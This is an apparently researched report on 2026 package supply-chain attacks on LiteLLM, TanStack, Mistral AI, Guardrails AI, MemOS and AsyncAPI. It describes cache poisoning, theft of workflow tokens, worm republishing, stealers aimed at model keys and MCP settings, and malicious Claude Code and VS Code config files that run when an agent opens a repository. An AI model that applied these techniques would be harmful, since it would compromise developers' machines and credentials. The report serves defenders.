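The attackers published version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found malicious code in both versions of the proxy's main file. The second version also contained a startup file, so its code could run whenever Python started.

| | 1.82.7 | 1.82.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the malicious code was | `proxy_server.py` | `proxy_server.py` and `litellm_init.pth` |
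| What started it | Importing the proxy module | Importing the proxy module, or starting Python |
| Server running the proxy | Reached | Reached |
| Program using LiteLLM only as a library | Normally not reached | Reached |
| Environment with LiteLLM installed but unused | Not reached | Reached |

The import trigger fired in fewer situations than the startup file, but it ran inside the proxy, where an organisation's model keys were likely to be. The startup file also affected people who had LiteLLM only because another package required it, and build servers that installed it and then ran an unrelated Python program.

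If a developer copies LiteLLM into a folder outside `site-packages` and adds that folder to Python's search path, Python ignores the `.pth` file, but importing the proxy still runs the malware. Version 1.82.8 had both triggers, so deleting the `.pth` file did not make the package safe.

Neither version needed an install hook to run its malware, although PyPI's report describes the malware as running on install. Version 1.82.7 could be installed without the malware ever running. The distinction mattered little for 1.82.8, because the next Python command in the same environment, including pip, would normally start the malware.

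### What the malware collected

The payload searched for environment variables, SSH keys (used to log in to servers), cloud credentials, database passwords, shell history and cryptocurrency wallet files. It also requested the temporary credentials issued to running servers from cloud providers' internal metadata services. SOCRadar reports that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the payload read the variables holding OpenAI and Anthropic keys. This payload was built to steal model keys, whereas the malware recovered from the Mastra attack mainly listed wallets and browsing history.

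The program encrypted the stolen data with a random key, then encrypted that key with a public key built into the malware. Only someone with the matching private key could decrypt the data, so a victim who had recorded the outgoing traffic could see that data had left but not which secrets it contained. The program sent the data to `models.litellm.cloud`, a domain the attackers controlled. LiteLLM's real domain is `litellm.ai`, so an administrator skimming the network logs of a company that used LiteLLM could easily have mistaken the traffic for normal activity.

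On Linux machines the malware also installed a background service called `sysmon`, the name of a well-known Microsoft monitoring tool. Datadog found that the service repeatedly contacted `checkmarx.zone`, a domain imitating the security company Checkmarx, and ran whatever program the server supplied.

The damage could spread further on Kubernetes, a system for running software across a group of machines. If the malware found a usable Kubernetes token, it read the secrets stored for the whole group and tried to start a privileged program on every machine, which could give the attackers control of servers that had never installed LiteLLM.

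### A crash gave it away

Callum McMahon, an engineer at the research company FutureSearch, found LiteLLM on a computer where he had not asked for it. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), it had been installed as a dependency of a plugin in Cursor, an AI code editor. The plugin used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools.

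A bug in the malware then crashed the machine. The startup file launched a second Python process to steal data. As that process started, it read the same startup file and launched another, so the number of processes grew exponentially. McMahon used Claude, Anthropic's model, to investigate. Willison (2026) reproduces part of the exchange, in which Claude confirmed in an isolated container that a fresh download contained the malicious file and suggested contacting PyPI's security address.

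A public warning appeared on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48 UTC. By then the attackers also controlled Dholakia's GitHub account, and at 12:49 they used it to close the warning without comment. Boost Security found that 293 of the 334 comments under the warning were variations on eight phrases such as "Thanks, that helped!" The 123 accounts that posted them were mostly years old and looked like real developers' accounts, which suggests that the attackers were using stolen logins. The spam made the warning harder to read, but PyPI still received 13 reports through its own reporting button.

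### How long the releases were available

LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined the two versions after about 40 minutes, but PyPI reports an exposure window of 2 hours and 32 minutes. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) puts the quarantine at about 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the first upload.

PyPI's figure is the most credible, because PyPI carried out the quarantine and its timeline agrees with the other records. PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. If that is measured from the upload of 1.82.7, the report arrived at about 11:58, ten minutes after the GitHub warning. A quarantine after 40 minutes would have come before anyone had reported the problem.

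The download counts differ for the same reason. Hnyk found 46,996 downloads of the two versions over 46 minutes in PyPI's public data, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over a longer window. At the rate Hnyk found, there would have been about 155,000 downloads in PyPI's window, so the difference in length more than explains the gap. As with Mastra, neither number is a count of victims, and the malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only on machines that imported the proxy.

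PyPI also used its count to estimate how often people install LiteLLM without pinning a version. The library normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, and the malicious versions averaged nearly 800. PyPI concluded that 40–50% of installs were taking the newest release.

### The response, and a second attack in October

PyPI quarantined the whole project, so for several hours nobody could install even the clean versions of LiteLLM. By 16:00 UTC, PyPI and LiteLLM's developers had deleted the two malicious releases. People who ran the official Docker image were safe because the developers had pinned the package versions in it.

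LiteLLM replaced its credentials, paused releases and hired Google's Mandiant team to investigate. Its developers compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with the source code on GitHub and found no tampering. On March 30 they released 1.83.0 from a new pipeline with isolated build environments. The project also adopted trusted publishing, so it no longer uses permanent PyPI tokens like the one the attackers stole.

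These changes did not prevent a second compromise. LiteLLM (2026) reported that on October 21 its own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version 1.107.0. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen login tokens for GitHub's command-line tool to push and approve the packages. In March they had needed a PyPI credential, and their upload had no matching release on GitHub. This time the project's normal release process published the malicious version with a valid signature.

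### What happened to the victims

At 12:58 UTC on March 24 the attackers began making BerriAI's private GitHub repositories public, exposing 70 in just over three minutes. Boost Security found several that appeared to contain customers' production deployments, and one with a private key for creating software licences. FutureSearch, one of the few outside companies to describe its own infection, reported minimal damage and no leak of user data.

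In August the security company CloudSEK linked the campaign to data from more than 2,500 organisations. Krebs describes all of them as victims of the LiteLLM attack, but the dates in the data do not support that. SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 organisations and found that 2,085 of them, or 95%, had data collected before March 24, before any malicious LiteLLM release existed. That data probably came through Trivy. The other 103 organisations first appear on March 24, and some of them may also have lost their data through Trivy.

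LiteLLM could have had more than 103 victims, since an organisation already exposed through Trivy could also have installed LiteLLM. The records also come from build systems, so they would tend to omit developers' own computers. SOCRadar treats every entry as a potential exposure and does not claim that anyone used the stolen credentials.

One serious break-in is well documented, but it came through the compromise of the Trivy scanner rather than LiteLLM. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, concluded with high confidence that attackers used that compromise to enter a European Commission cloud account and took about 91.7 GB of compressed data. Researchers at Wiz, whose work McCarthy summarises, tracked how the attackers used credentials from several of the compromises, including LiteLLM's. The attackers tested the keys automatically, began mapping victims'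 cloud accounts within 24 hours, and then copied code repositories and stored data. McCarthy's summary does not identify which victims lost their keys through LiteLLM.

### TeamPCP

Researchers attribute the attack to TeamPCP, a cybercrime group that emerged in late 2025 and makes money from extortion and from selling access to other criminals. Google tracks it as UNC6780. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, told Krebs that the group was "a peer community of individually-skilled actors" and had no single operator.

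The group claimed the attack openly. While the attackers controlled Dholakia's account, they changed the descriptions of 15 company repositories to "teampcp owns BerriAI", and the malware named its archive of stolen data `tpcp.tar.gz`. These signs alone would prove little, because another group could have used the name.

The technical links are harder to fake. The LiteLLM malware took further instructions from `checkmarx.zone`, a domain that attackers had used a day earlier when they compromised Checkmarx's tools. Dream's *TeamPCP How a Security Scanner Took Down the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found the same public encryption key in the Checkmarx and Trivy malware. A copycat who reused that key would have collected data that only the original group could decrypt. Datadog found a similar match between LiteLLM and Telnyx, a telephony library that attackers compromised on PyPI three days later.

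Boost Security also compared the accounts that spammed the two GitHub discussions and found that 89 of the 95 it had identified in the Trivy discussion reappeared in LiteLLM's. Together with the shared domain, this overlap is strong evidence that the same people carried out both attacks, although two groups could in principle have hired the same spam service.

It is less clear that the attackers were targeting AI developers. Krebs describes the LiteLLM attack as targeting AI infrastructure, while the security company Trend Micro uses the phrase "high-value collateral". The order of events favours Trend Micro's reading, because the attackers first compromised a general-purpose scanner and could then choose among the projects whose credentials it had exposed. They may still have chosen LiteLLM for the keys its users hold.

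On August 27, Australian police announced charges against two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23. Police allege that both were "principal participants" (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). At the press conference, police estimated that the wider campaign had potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations and enabled the theft of over half a million credentials (transcript in ramimac, 2026, *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement*). An FBI representative said that the bureau was investigating other people in several countries.

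## Mistral AI, UiPath and Guardrails AI, May 2026: malware that republished other packages

In April 2026 attackers compromised `@automagik/genie`, an agent tool that the company Namastex publishes on npm. It was an early case of a package worm in agent tooling. A package worm is malware that uses one victim's publishing rights to infect other packages. This one was related to a worm called CanisterWorm.

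A package worm works in a loop:

1. A developer or build server installs an infected package, and the malware runs.
2. The malware searches the machine for credentials that can publish packages.
3. It asks the registry which packages those credentials control.
4. It downloads the latest release of each one, adds a copy of itself, raises the version number and publishes the result.
5. Other people install the new releases, and the malware runs on their machines.

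Most infections don't spread, because most people who install a package can't publish one. But maintainers also install other people's packages, and their build servers may do so many times a day. Malware on one maintainer's computer or build server can be enough to infect every package in a scope.

On May 11 a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud spread on a large scale by republishing other packages. It started in TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for web applications. Within six hours it had reached packages from three companies whose products developers use to build agents: Mistral AI, which makes language models; UiPath, which sells software for automating business tasks; and Guardrails AI, whose Python library checks the output of language models.

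Unit 42 traces the worm's family back to Shai-Hulud, which spread through npm in September 2025. The "Mini" variant appeared on April 29, 2026, in four npm packages for developers who work with SAP's business software. Every earlier outbreak began with a stolen or phished credential, but in May the attacker got into TanStack's build without one.

### How the attacker got into TanStack's build

On GitHub, an outsider proposes a change by copying the repository (a fork), editing the copy and opening a pull request. GitHub normally doesn't run automated checks on a newcomer's pull request until a maintainer approves them. One of TanStack's checks, which measured how much a change would enlarge the library, used a different trigger, `pull_request_target`. This trigger skips the approval and runs the check in the context of the main repository. It is safe for chores such as adding labels, but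 TanStack's check also built the outsider's code, so anyone with a GitHub account could run a program in that context.

The person who wrote the check had seen the danger and tried to give that job read-only access. But the restriction didn't cover the cache, where GitHub keeps downloaded packages between runs to speed up later builds, because GitHub's cache step saves files with its own internal token. TanStack's release workflow read from the same cache.

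TanStack's *Postmortem*, which Tanner Linsley wrote on the day of the attack, gives the sequence (all times UTC):

- At 11:11 the attacker put malicious code into a pull request, and the check ran it. The code planted altered files among the downloaded packages.
- At 11:29 the check saved those packages, 1.1 GB in all, under the name that the release workflow would look for. The attacker could work out the name in advance because it contains a checksum of TanStack's public lockfile.
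- At 11:31 the attacker replaced the proposed change with an empty one, closed the pull request and deleted the branch.
- At 19:15 and 19:16 a maintainer merged two ordinary fixes from other people. Each merge started the release workflow, which restored the attacker's files from the cache and ran them.
- At 19:20 and 19:26 the malware published two batches of packages to npm. In six minutes it had uploaded 84 malicious versions, two for each of 42 packages.

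The malware published packages through TanStack's trusted publishing. The release workflow had permission to request a short-lived identity token, and the malware took the token from the memory of the GitHub program running the job. It then uploaded the packages directly to npm. The workflow's own publishing step never ran because the tests before it had failed.

That day, TanStack had not yet confirmed from its logs that the size check had called the cache step. But a cache entry with exactly the right name appeared 18 minutes after the outsider's code arrived, which makes any other explanation very unlikely. The project has since switched to a cache step with safer defaults, according to heise's *After cyberattacks*.

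None of these techniques was new. A researcher had described this kind of cache poisoning in 2024, and the attacker copied the token-reading script from a March 2025 attack, including the comment that credited its source.

### Why the malicious releases had valid provenance

The TanStack releases carried valid provenance attestations, although nobody at TanStack had meant to publish them. The attestations were valid because every check behind them gave the right answer:

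1. TanStack had registered the workflow `release.yml`, in its repository `TanStack/router`, as a trusted publisher on npm.
2. A maintainer merged a genuine fix, and GitHub started that workflow from the main branch.
3. GitHub issued an identity token for that workflow. The repository, workflow and branch it named were all correct.
4. The malware, running inside the workflow, used this identity to upload the packages. npm could check which workflow the request came from, but not which program inside the workflow had made it.
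5. Sigstore, a public service for signing software, recorded that `release.yml` had built the packages from the main branch.

Such an attestation proves which workflow a release came from, but not that the release contains only the workflow's original source code. TanStack's main branch never contained the malware, which had arrived through the cache. A developer who followed the attestation back to GitHub would therefore have found clean code and a routine bug fix. To notice the attack, they would have had to compare the package with its source and find an extra file of about 2.3 MB, `router_init.js`.

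Unit 42 calls this the first documented case of a worm publishing npm packages with valid provenance at SLSA Build Level 3. SLSA is a framework for grading how well a build process resists tampering, and Level 3 has demanding requirements.

Unit 42 also blames TanStack's npm settings, which it says trusted the whole repository rather than one workflow on a protected branch. But by TanStack's account, the uploads came from `release.yml` on the main branch, so npm would have accepted them under the narrower setting too. TanStack instead points to the lack of review, because trusted publishing doesn't require anyone to approve each release.

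Requiring attestations would still stop simpler attacks, such as the one on Mastra, and might have caught the malicious release of Mistral AI's Python package, one of those that followed TanStack's. Averlon's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg*, a copy of the package's security advisory, notes that the release had no matching tag, commit or workflow run and had bypassed the project's trusted publishing.

### From 42 packages to 169

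JFrog analyzed the worm's code and found two ways it could publish packages. If it found an npm token on the machine, it queried npm for the packages that token could change. If it was running inside a GitHub workflow with trusted publishing, it requested an identity token and exchanged it for the right to publish. A project that had removed all its stored tokens could therefore still spread the worm.

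In the code that JFrog published, the worm raises the last part of a package's version number by three. The last clean version of `@tanstack/react-router` was 1.169.2, and the malicious versions were 1.169.5 and 1.169.8. The worm's second run apparently downloaded the first run's infected release as the latest version and infected it again.

Repeated infection may also explain why some packages had many more malicious versions than others. UiPath's had one each, while `@beproduct/nestjs-auth` had 18. The worm may simply have published another version each time it ran on a machine with rights to the package. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) suggests a less simple explanation, that the attacker used different strategies for different targets.

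*Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, which Silva wrote for Aikido, counts 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages, and Unit 42 gives the same figures for the end of the day. SafeDep counts 404 versions of 172 packages, including two on PyPI. Most of the difference comes from the `@squawk` scope, which holds aviation data packages. Silva's list has 87 malicious versions there, while Wiz (2026) lists 110 because it includes one more version of nearly every package. Silva wrote that the Aikido list was still changing, so the larger count is probably more complete.

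The number of people affected is much less certain. Unit 42's estimate of 520 million downloads "in the affected window" is too high to be the number of malicious installs. JFrog puts the normal downloads of all the affected packages at more than 200 million a week. At that rate, there would have been about six million downloads in the five hours when the attacker was publishing, and many of those would have been older, clean versions. TanStack did not know how many people had installed its malicious releases and planned to ask npm.

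An outside researcher publicly reported the TanStack releases at about 19:50, half an hour after the first upload. TanStack had no alerts to tell it when its own packages were published. TanStack thinks it was lucky that the malware broke the tests, because an attack that left them working could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. The maintainers couldn't remove most of the releases, since npm doesn't let them unpublish a package that other packages depend on. They marked all 84 as deprecated and had to wait for npm to take the files down.

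### Agent packages on npm that could not run the malware

UiPath had the most infected packages of the three companies. Silva lists 66 in the `@uipath` scope, including `@uipath/agent-sdk` and `@uipath/agent-tool`. Mistral AI had three on npm: the official JavaScript client for its models and the versions of that client for Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Each had three malicious releases.

All of these releases contained the worm, but it couldn't start. The attacker had added an install hook that ran a small loader, `setup.mjs`. The loader downloaded Bun, an alternative to Node.js, and tried to use it to run `tanstack_runner.js`, but the file in the package was called `router_init.js`. SafeDep concludes that the attacker reused a template from the TanStack attack without updating the filename.

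Wiz reported on May 13 that this mistake had disabled the malware in both companies' npm packages. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) confirms this for Mistral's packages. The two companies account for 75 of the 373 malicious versions, so at least a fifth of the malicious npm releases could not steal anything or infect anyone else.

The loader in TanStack's packages worked. The attacker added an optional dependency, `@tanstack/setup`, which npm had to fetch from GitHub. When npm installs a dependency from a Git repository, it runs a preparation script supplied by the package, and this script started the malware. The script was written to exit with an error afterwards. Because the dependency was optional, npm ignored the error and finished the installation normally.

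The address of that dependency pointed to `tanstack/router`, TanStack's real repository, so a reviewer who checked where the dependency came from would have seen TanStack's name. The malicious commit was in the attacker's fork. GitHub stores the commits of a repository and its forks together, so a commit in a fork can also be reached through the original's address. SafeDep took the address as evidence that the attacker had write access to TanStack's repository, but this method didn't require it.

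### The Python packages

The attack crossed to PyPI early on May 12, UTC. The malicious releases there ran their code on import.

| Release | What started the malware | Did it run? |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack's packages (npm) | Installing the package, through a Git dependency | Yes |
| Mistral AI's and UiPath's packages (npm) | Installing the package, through an install hook | No, the loader named a missing file |
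| `mistralai` 2.4.6 (PyPI) | Importing the package on Linux | Yes |
| `guardrails-ai` 0.10.1 (PyPI) | Importing the package on Linux | Yes |

The attackers added about 15 lines of code to the end of `__init__.py` in `guardrails-ai` and made no attempt to hide them. The code downloaded a file called `transformers.pyz` from `git-tanstack.com`, a domain the attackers controlled, and ran it. The file's name resembles that of Transformers, a popular Python library for running AI models. The code in `mistralai` did much the same, but fetched the file from a bare IP address.

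Victims received different files depending on when they imported the package. When JFrog first downloaded `transformers.pyz`, the file held only a taunt from TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM attack in March. The attackers later replaced it with a program that steals credentials. According to Averlon, the code in `mistralai` skipped the download if the file was already on the disk. A machine that had fetched the harmless version would therefore have kept it until somebody deleted it. The code that SafeDep recovered from `guardrails-ai` didn't check for an existing file, so it would have fetched the new program at the next import.

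The stealer collected cloud credentials, SSH keys and entries from password managers such as 1Password. JFrog found that it also read the settings of AI tools, including those of Claude Desktop and the lists of MCP servers used by the editors Cursor and VS Code. These settings often contain keys because an MCP server usually needs a credential for the service it connects to.

Wiz found that on computers set up for Israel or Iran, the program also had a one-in-six chance of playing a sound file at full volume and trying to delete everything on the machine. The first version of the deletion command would have failed on most modern Linux systems, but by May 13 the attackers had prepared a corrected one.

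The attackers gained the ability to publish the two companies' packages in different ways. Mistral AI traced the attack to one developer's device and found no effect on its wider infrastructure. Its Python project used trusted publishing, so the attackers must have had some other credential that PyPI still accepted, as the Mastra attacker had on npm.

The attackers stole a Guardrails AI employee's GitHub token. Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package*, which summarises the company's advisory, reports that they used it to start workflows in several of the company's repositories, exposing the secrets they needed to publish on PyPI. The worm collected GitHub tokens, so it may have supplied this one, but Gurucul doesn't report how the theft happened.

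Both Python releases were available for only a few hours. `mistralai` 2.4.6 appeared at about 00:05 UTC and stayed up for about three hours. Mistral AI's npm releases were available from 22:45 to 01:53 UTC, according to GitLab's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7* (2026). Guardrails AI's malicious release was uploaded at about 01:00 UTC and discovered within about two hours, according to the company's advisory, reproduced in CIRCL's *GHSA-XMPW-2VMM-P4P6* (2026).

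The same advisory reports no evidence that user data left through Guardrails AI's own systems. People who imported the package could still have had data stolen, because the stealer sent what it took directly to the attackers' server.

### A trap for people who revoked their tokens

On npm, the working version of the worm searched for much the same cloud, GitHub and SSH credentials as the LiteLLM malware. It sent them through Session, an encrypted messenger that relays messages through many independent servers, so defenders had no single server to seize. If it had a suitable GitHub token, it could also create a public repository in the victim's account and upload the stolen data there.

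The attackers made it dangerous to revoke a stolen token, which is the normal response to a theft. On developers' computers, the worm installed a background program called `gh-token-monitor`, which checked every minute whether a stolen GitHub token still worked. If GitHub rejected the token, the program deleted the user's home folder. Wiz found that the worm installed the program only for tokens that met several conditions, including organisation membership and write access to a repository, and that the program stopped by itself after 24 hours.

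On the day, TanStack advised replacing every credential on an affected machine. Anyone who did this before removing the monitor could have lost their files. JFrog and Wiz later advised removing the monitor first.

### Configuration files that infected coding agents

The worm could also spread without a registry. It used stolen GitHub tokens to add files to the victim's repositories, including `.claude/settings.json` and `.vscode/tasks.json`. The first holds settings for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the second lists tasks for the editor VS Code. Both can contain commands that run automatically when somebody opens the project, and the worm's versions started a copy of the malware stored beside them.

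A developer could therefore infect their machine by downloading a colleague's branch and opening it, without installing any package. SafeDep says this requires no further action from the developer. That may be too strong for VS Code, which normally asks whether to trust a new folder before running the folder's tasks, but many developers will say yes to a repository from their own company.

SafeDep also found that the worm avoided certain branches. The branch names were encrypted, but SafeDep thinks they were probably those of the main and release branches, where colleagues would be more likely to review a new commit. The commits carried the name "claude" and an email address made to look like that of Anthropic's model, so they would not stand out to teams that use coding agents and see many such commits.

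The malicious settings files would also have stayed in the repository after a developer uninstalled the infected package or deleted `node_modules`. Unit 42 found the same method in the SAP outbreak in April, two weeks before the TanStack attack.

### The source code release and later outbreaks

On the evening of May 12, someone published the worm's complete source code on GitHub. Unit 42 attributes the release to TeamPCP. The repositories were soon removed, but by then others could have copied the code, which included tools for poisoning a build cache and taking identity tokens from a running workflow.

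A week later, on May 19, attackers took over the npm account `atool`, which belonged to a maintainer of the `@antv` data-visualisation libraries. In about an hour they published 639 malicious versions of 323 packages, which Unit 42 calls the most in a single hour of any Shai-Hulud outbreak. Shah reports in *Mini Shai-Hulud strikes again* that stolen tokens had already been used to create more than 2,700 GitHub repositories. The same day, attackers also compromised `durabletask`, a Microsoft library for building workflows that can resume after an interruption.

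Some of the victims faced demands for money. *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (Grafana Labs, 2026) describes how the TanStack attack led to a break-in at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. The company found that the attackers had reached only its GitHub environment and not customers' production systems, and it hired Mandiant for an independent check.

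On June 1 a worm called Miasma appeared in at least 32 packages in Red Hat's `@redhat-cloud-services` scope. It derived from the published code and, like Mini Shai-Hulud, planted configuration files that ran when somebody opened a repository in a coding agent. Unit 42 traced the attack to an employee's stolen GitHub account. The attacker used the account to push commits that belonged to no branch, which avoided code review, and then started workflows that released the packages through trusted publishing.

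These releases also had valid provenance, but their attestations would have been more useful to an investigator than TanStack's because they pointed to the malicious commits the attacker had put in Red Hat's repositories, whereas TanStack's pointed to clean code. A rule that accepted only releases from a reviewed branch would probably have stopped the Red Hat attack, but it would have allowed the TanStack releases.

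The infections continued in August, when a worm reached Keyv, a JavaScript library that gives programs a common way to store data in different databases.

### Who was responsible

Wiz attributes the May 11 attack to TeamPCP with high confidence. As with LiteLLM, the code is better evidence than the group's name, which appeared in `transformers.pyz` and on the `git-tanstack.com` website. Unit 42 found the same custom cipher in the TanStack malware, the SAP packages and a malicious April 22 release of the command-line tool for Bitwarden, a password manager. Nobody outside the group is known to have had that code at the time.

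The release of the source code on May 12 made this kind of comparison much less useful, because a later match might mean only that somebody had downloaded the published code, not that the same people were at work. Unit 42 still attributes the `@antv` attack to TeamPCP, but warns against naming the group based on shared code alone. It considers Miasma's methods consistent with TeamPCP's but leaves the attacker's identity open.

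## MemOS, September 2026: malware started by the agent's own memory functions

On September 23, 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of two packages from MemOS, a memory framework for AI agents. Both packages ran their malware when used, not when installed. The Python package started it on import, as the `mistralai` and `guardrails-ai` releases had in May. The npm package started it whenever an agent searched its memory, and passed the malware the text the user had just typed.

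### What the plugin does

A language model can use information from an earlier conversation only if a program saves it and adds it to a later prompt. MemOS, an open-source project from the company MemTensor, does this for agents. MemTensor publishes a Python library, `MemoryOS`, on PyPI and a plugin, `@memtensor/memos-cloud-openclaw-plugin`, on npm. The plugin connects MemTensor's memory service to OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent.

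StepSecurity, quoted in The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026), describes the plugin's normal work as recalling memories before the agent processes a prompt and adding new ones after a run. An invented request shows the order of events:

1. The user types "Book my usual hotel in Lyon."
2. OpenClaw passes this text to the plugin, which asks the memory service for anything relevant and gets back the hotel's name.
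3. OpenClaw adds the name to the prompt, and the agent makes the booking.
4. The plugin stores the new trip.

In step 2, the plugin has to read the user's message to find relevant memories. Malicious code inside the plugin can therefore read every such message without breaking into anything else.

### How the attacker got the publishing tokens

MemTensor released its packages from GitHub workflows that used stored publishing tokens. According to SafeDep's reconstruction, summarised in the Russian news report *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (Antipov, 2026), the attacker added code to these workflows to copy the npm and PyPI tokens just before the publishing step. The attacker worked on short-lived branches for npm, creating and deleting them several times, and used commits outside the main branch for PyPI. Anyone watching only the main branch would probably have missed both.

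The attacker needed write access to the repositories to do this. 林 (2026) writes in *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵*, a Taiwanese report based on foreign coverage, that the malicious code came in through a maintainer's GitHub account. Nobody has confirmed how the attacker got into the account.

### Malicious versions between clean ones

The malicious releases appeared between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC. They were `MemoryOS` 2.0.34 on PyPI and versions 0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25 of the plugin on npm. Plugin versions 0.1.22 and 0.1.24 were clean.

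林 suggests that the attacker was testing improvements to the malware. That could explain the three malicious versions, but it explains the clean ones less well. MemTensor's normal release process may have published the clean versions from unaltered code, though this is a guess.

A project that required the plugin at `^0.1.20` would have accepted all five versions, so the version it got depended on the minute it ran the install. A developer who inspected 0.1.24 would have found nothing wrong.

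Socket published a warning by its researcher Karlo Zanki, *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026), at 09:16 UTC that morning. When The Hacker News reported the attack later that day, PyPI had quarantined `MemoryOS`, but people could still download the malicious npm versions. Those versions were therefore available for more than three hours, and possibly for days. According to Antipov, npm had removed them by September 28, and the `latest` tag pointed to 0.1.24.

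### What started the malware

The malware, sckit, is a compiled program written in Go, with versions for Windows, macOS and Linux. In the npm plugin, it was in a hidden folder named `.sckit`, and a small JavaScript file launched it on two occasions.

The first was the start of OpenClaw's gateway, the long-running process that receives messages for the agent, and the second was each memory recall. StepSecurity found that the launcher passed its own process's environment variables to sckit. During a recall, it also passed the user's prompt, in a variable that 林 identifies as `SCKIT_EVENT_TEXT`.

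In the Python package, the attacker put the trigger in the code that sets up logging, the record a program keeps of its own activity. 林 reports that `configure_logging()` called another function, which started sckit. The Hacker News reports that sckit started as soon as a program imported the `memos` module. Both accounts would be correct if importing the module also sets up its logging, which is common in Python libraries.

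Earlier malware had also run during an agent's work. OSV's *MAL-2026-4208* (2026) describes ten npm packages that one account published over about two days in May. They posed as MCP servers offering security checks for cryptocurrency developers and stole credentials at installation and every time an agent called one of their tools. The MemOS plugin, by contrast, was a genuine product that had worked properly until the day of the attack.

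### What an install hook would have missed

Many organisations install packages on a build server, put them in a container image and run that image on other machines, where install hooks don't run. The malware in the MemOS packages ran on whichever machine ran the agent or the Python program.

When a package is installed, users haven't yet given the agent any prompts. Their later prompts can contain contracts, customer records, error logs and sometimes passwords, which an install hook can reach only by leaving behind a second program to find them. The Mastra backdoor was such a program, but its operators would still have had to work out where each victim's agent stored its conversations. The MemOS launcher already had the text when the agent's memory functions called it.

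The malware could also steal data repeatedly, because it ran with each memory recall, whereas an install hook normally runs only once. Someone who replaced their stolen keys but kept the malicious plugin would have exposed the new keys the next time the agent started.

It is less certain that sckit sent anyone's prompts to the attacker. 林 says that passing the text to the malware leaked sensitive data, but StepSecurity's finding, as quoted, is only that the launcher passed it the text. The published lists of what sckit stole include credentials but no conversations. sckit may have searched each prompt for pasted keys and ignored the rest. Victims can't rely on that, and should treat anything typed to the agent while the plugin was active as exposed.

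### What sckit collected

sckit searched the home directory and the environment variables of running processes. Socket's analysis, which The Hacker News summarises, lists tokens for npm, PyPI, GitHub and GitLab; AWS and SSH keys; and credentials for HashiCorp Vault, a program in which companies store their secrets. It also took keys for Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and for the messaging, payment and e-mail services Slack, Stripe and SendGrid.

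Besides the items on that list, sckit collected any environment variable that appeared to hold an API key, a password or a database address. It would therefore very probably have taken OpenAI and Anthropic keys, which the list doesn't name. It sent what it found to `skyleen.fr` and its subdomains.

SafeDep found that sckit also accepted signed tasks from a control server. Such signatures normally prevent anyone who seizes the server from ordering the malware to shut down.

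### Code for spreading, but no observed spread

sckit contained the parts of a package worm. 林 names a function called `recursivePublish`, and Antipov lists commands for raising a package's version number, publishing it to npm, and uploading to PyPI with twine, a standard upload tool. SafeDep found templates for inserting sckit into npm packages, Python packages and GitHub workflows. The workflow template would have run it after every push to the repository. On a machine with tokens for both registries, one copy of sckit could have infected packages on each.

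Nobody observed it doing so. Aikido searched public repositories for the prepared workflow and the helper files and found neither. As of September 28, MemTensor's two packages were the only confirmed cases. The search could not cover private repositories, so it could have missed a few infections.

Some reports call sckit a worm, and it was designed as one. But the attacker had taken a token for each of the two registries from MemTensor's workflows, so sckit's appearance on both at once is not evidence that it spread.

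### AsyncAPI, July 2026: malware that ran on import

Two months earlier, an attacker had used an import trigger in npm packages from AsyncAPI, a standard for describing how programs exchange messages. The packages are general developer tools, not agent software, but the attack is unusually well documented. Microsoft (2026) identified it on July 14 and published a timeline based on GitHub's and npm's records.

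At 05:11 UTC, a workflow that builds previews of AsyncAPI's documentation processed an outsider's pull request. The workflow used `pull_request_target`, the same trigger as TanStack's size check, and had access to the repository's secrets. Less than two hours later, somebody pushed malicious commits as `asyncapi-bot`, the project's automated account.

Microsoft says in its overview that the attacker stole the bot's token through this workflow. It is more cautious in its detailed account, because the log shows that the workflow processed the malicious commit but does not show that any secret was sent out. Theft through the workflow is still the most likely explanation, given the timing and the workflow's access. The project already knew of the weakness, which someone had demonstrated on April 29, and a fix proposed on May 17 was still under review.

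The commits set off AsyncAPI's normal release workflows, which published five malicious versions of four packages:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 07:10 | `@asyncapi/generator` 3.3.1 and two related packages published |
| 08:06 | `@asyncapi/specs` 6.11.2-alpha.1, a test version, published |
| 08:30 | `@asyncapi/specs` 6.11.2 published with the same malicious code |
| 08:49 | First download of 6.11.2 that Microsoft observed in another project |

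Write access to the repository was enough in both attacks, although MemTensor had stored tokens and AsyncAPI used trusted publishing, which left no npm token to steal. The AsyncAPI releases carried valid attestations that correctly recorded the unauthorised commits, as in the Red Hat attack in June.

The attacker had put the malicious code in files that load when a program imports the package. The code started a hidden Node.js process, which downloaded an 8.2 MB file from IPFS, a network in which many computers can serve copies of the same file. The downloaded file contained a version of Miasma, a name that had first appeared in the Red Hat attack.

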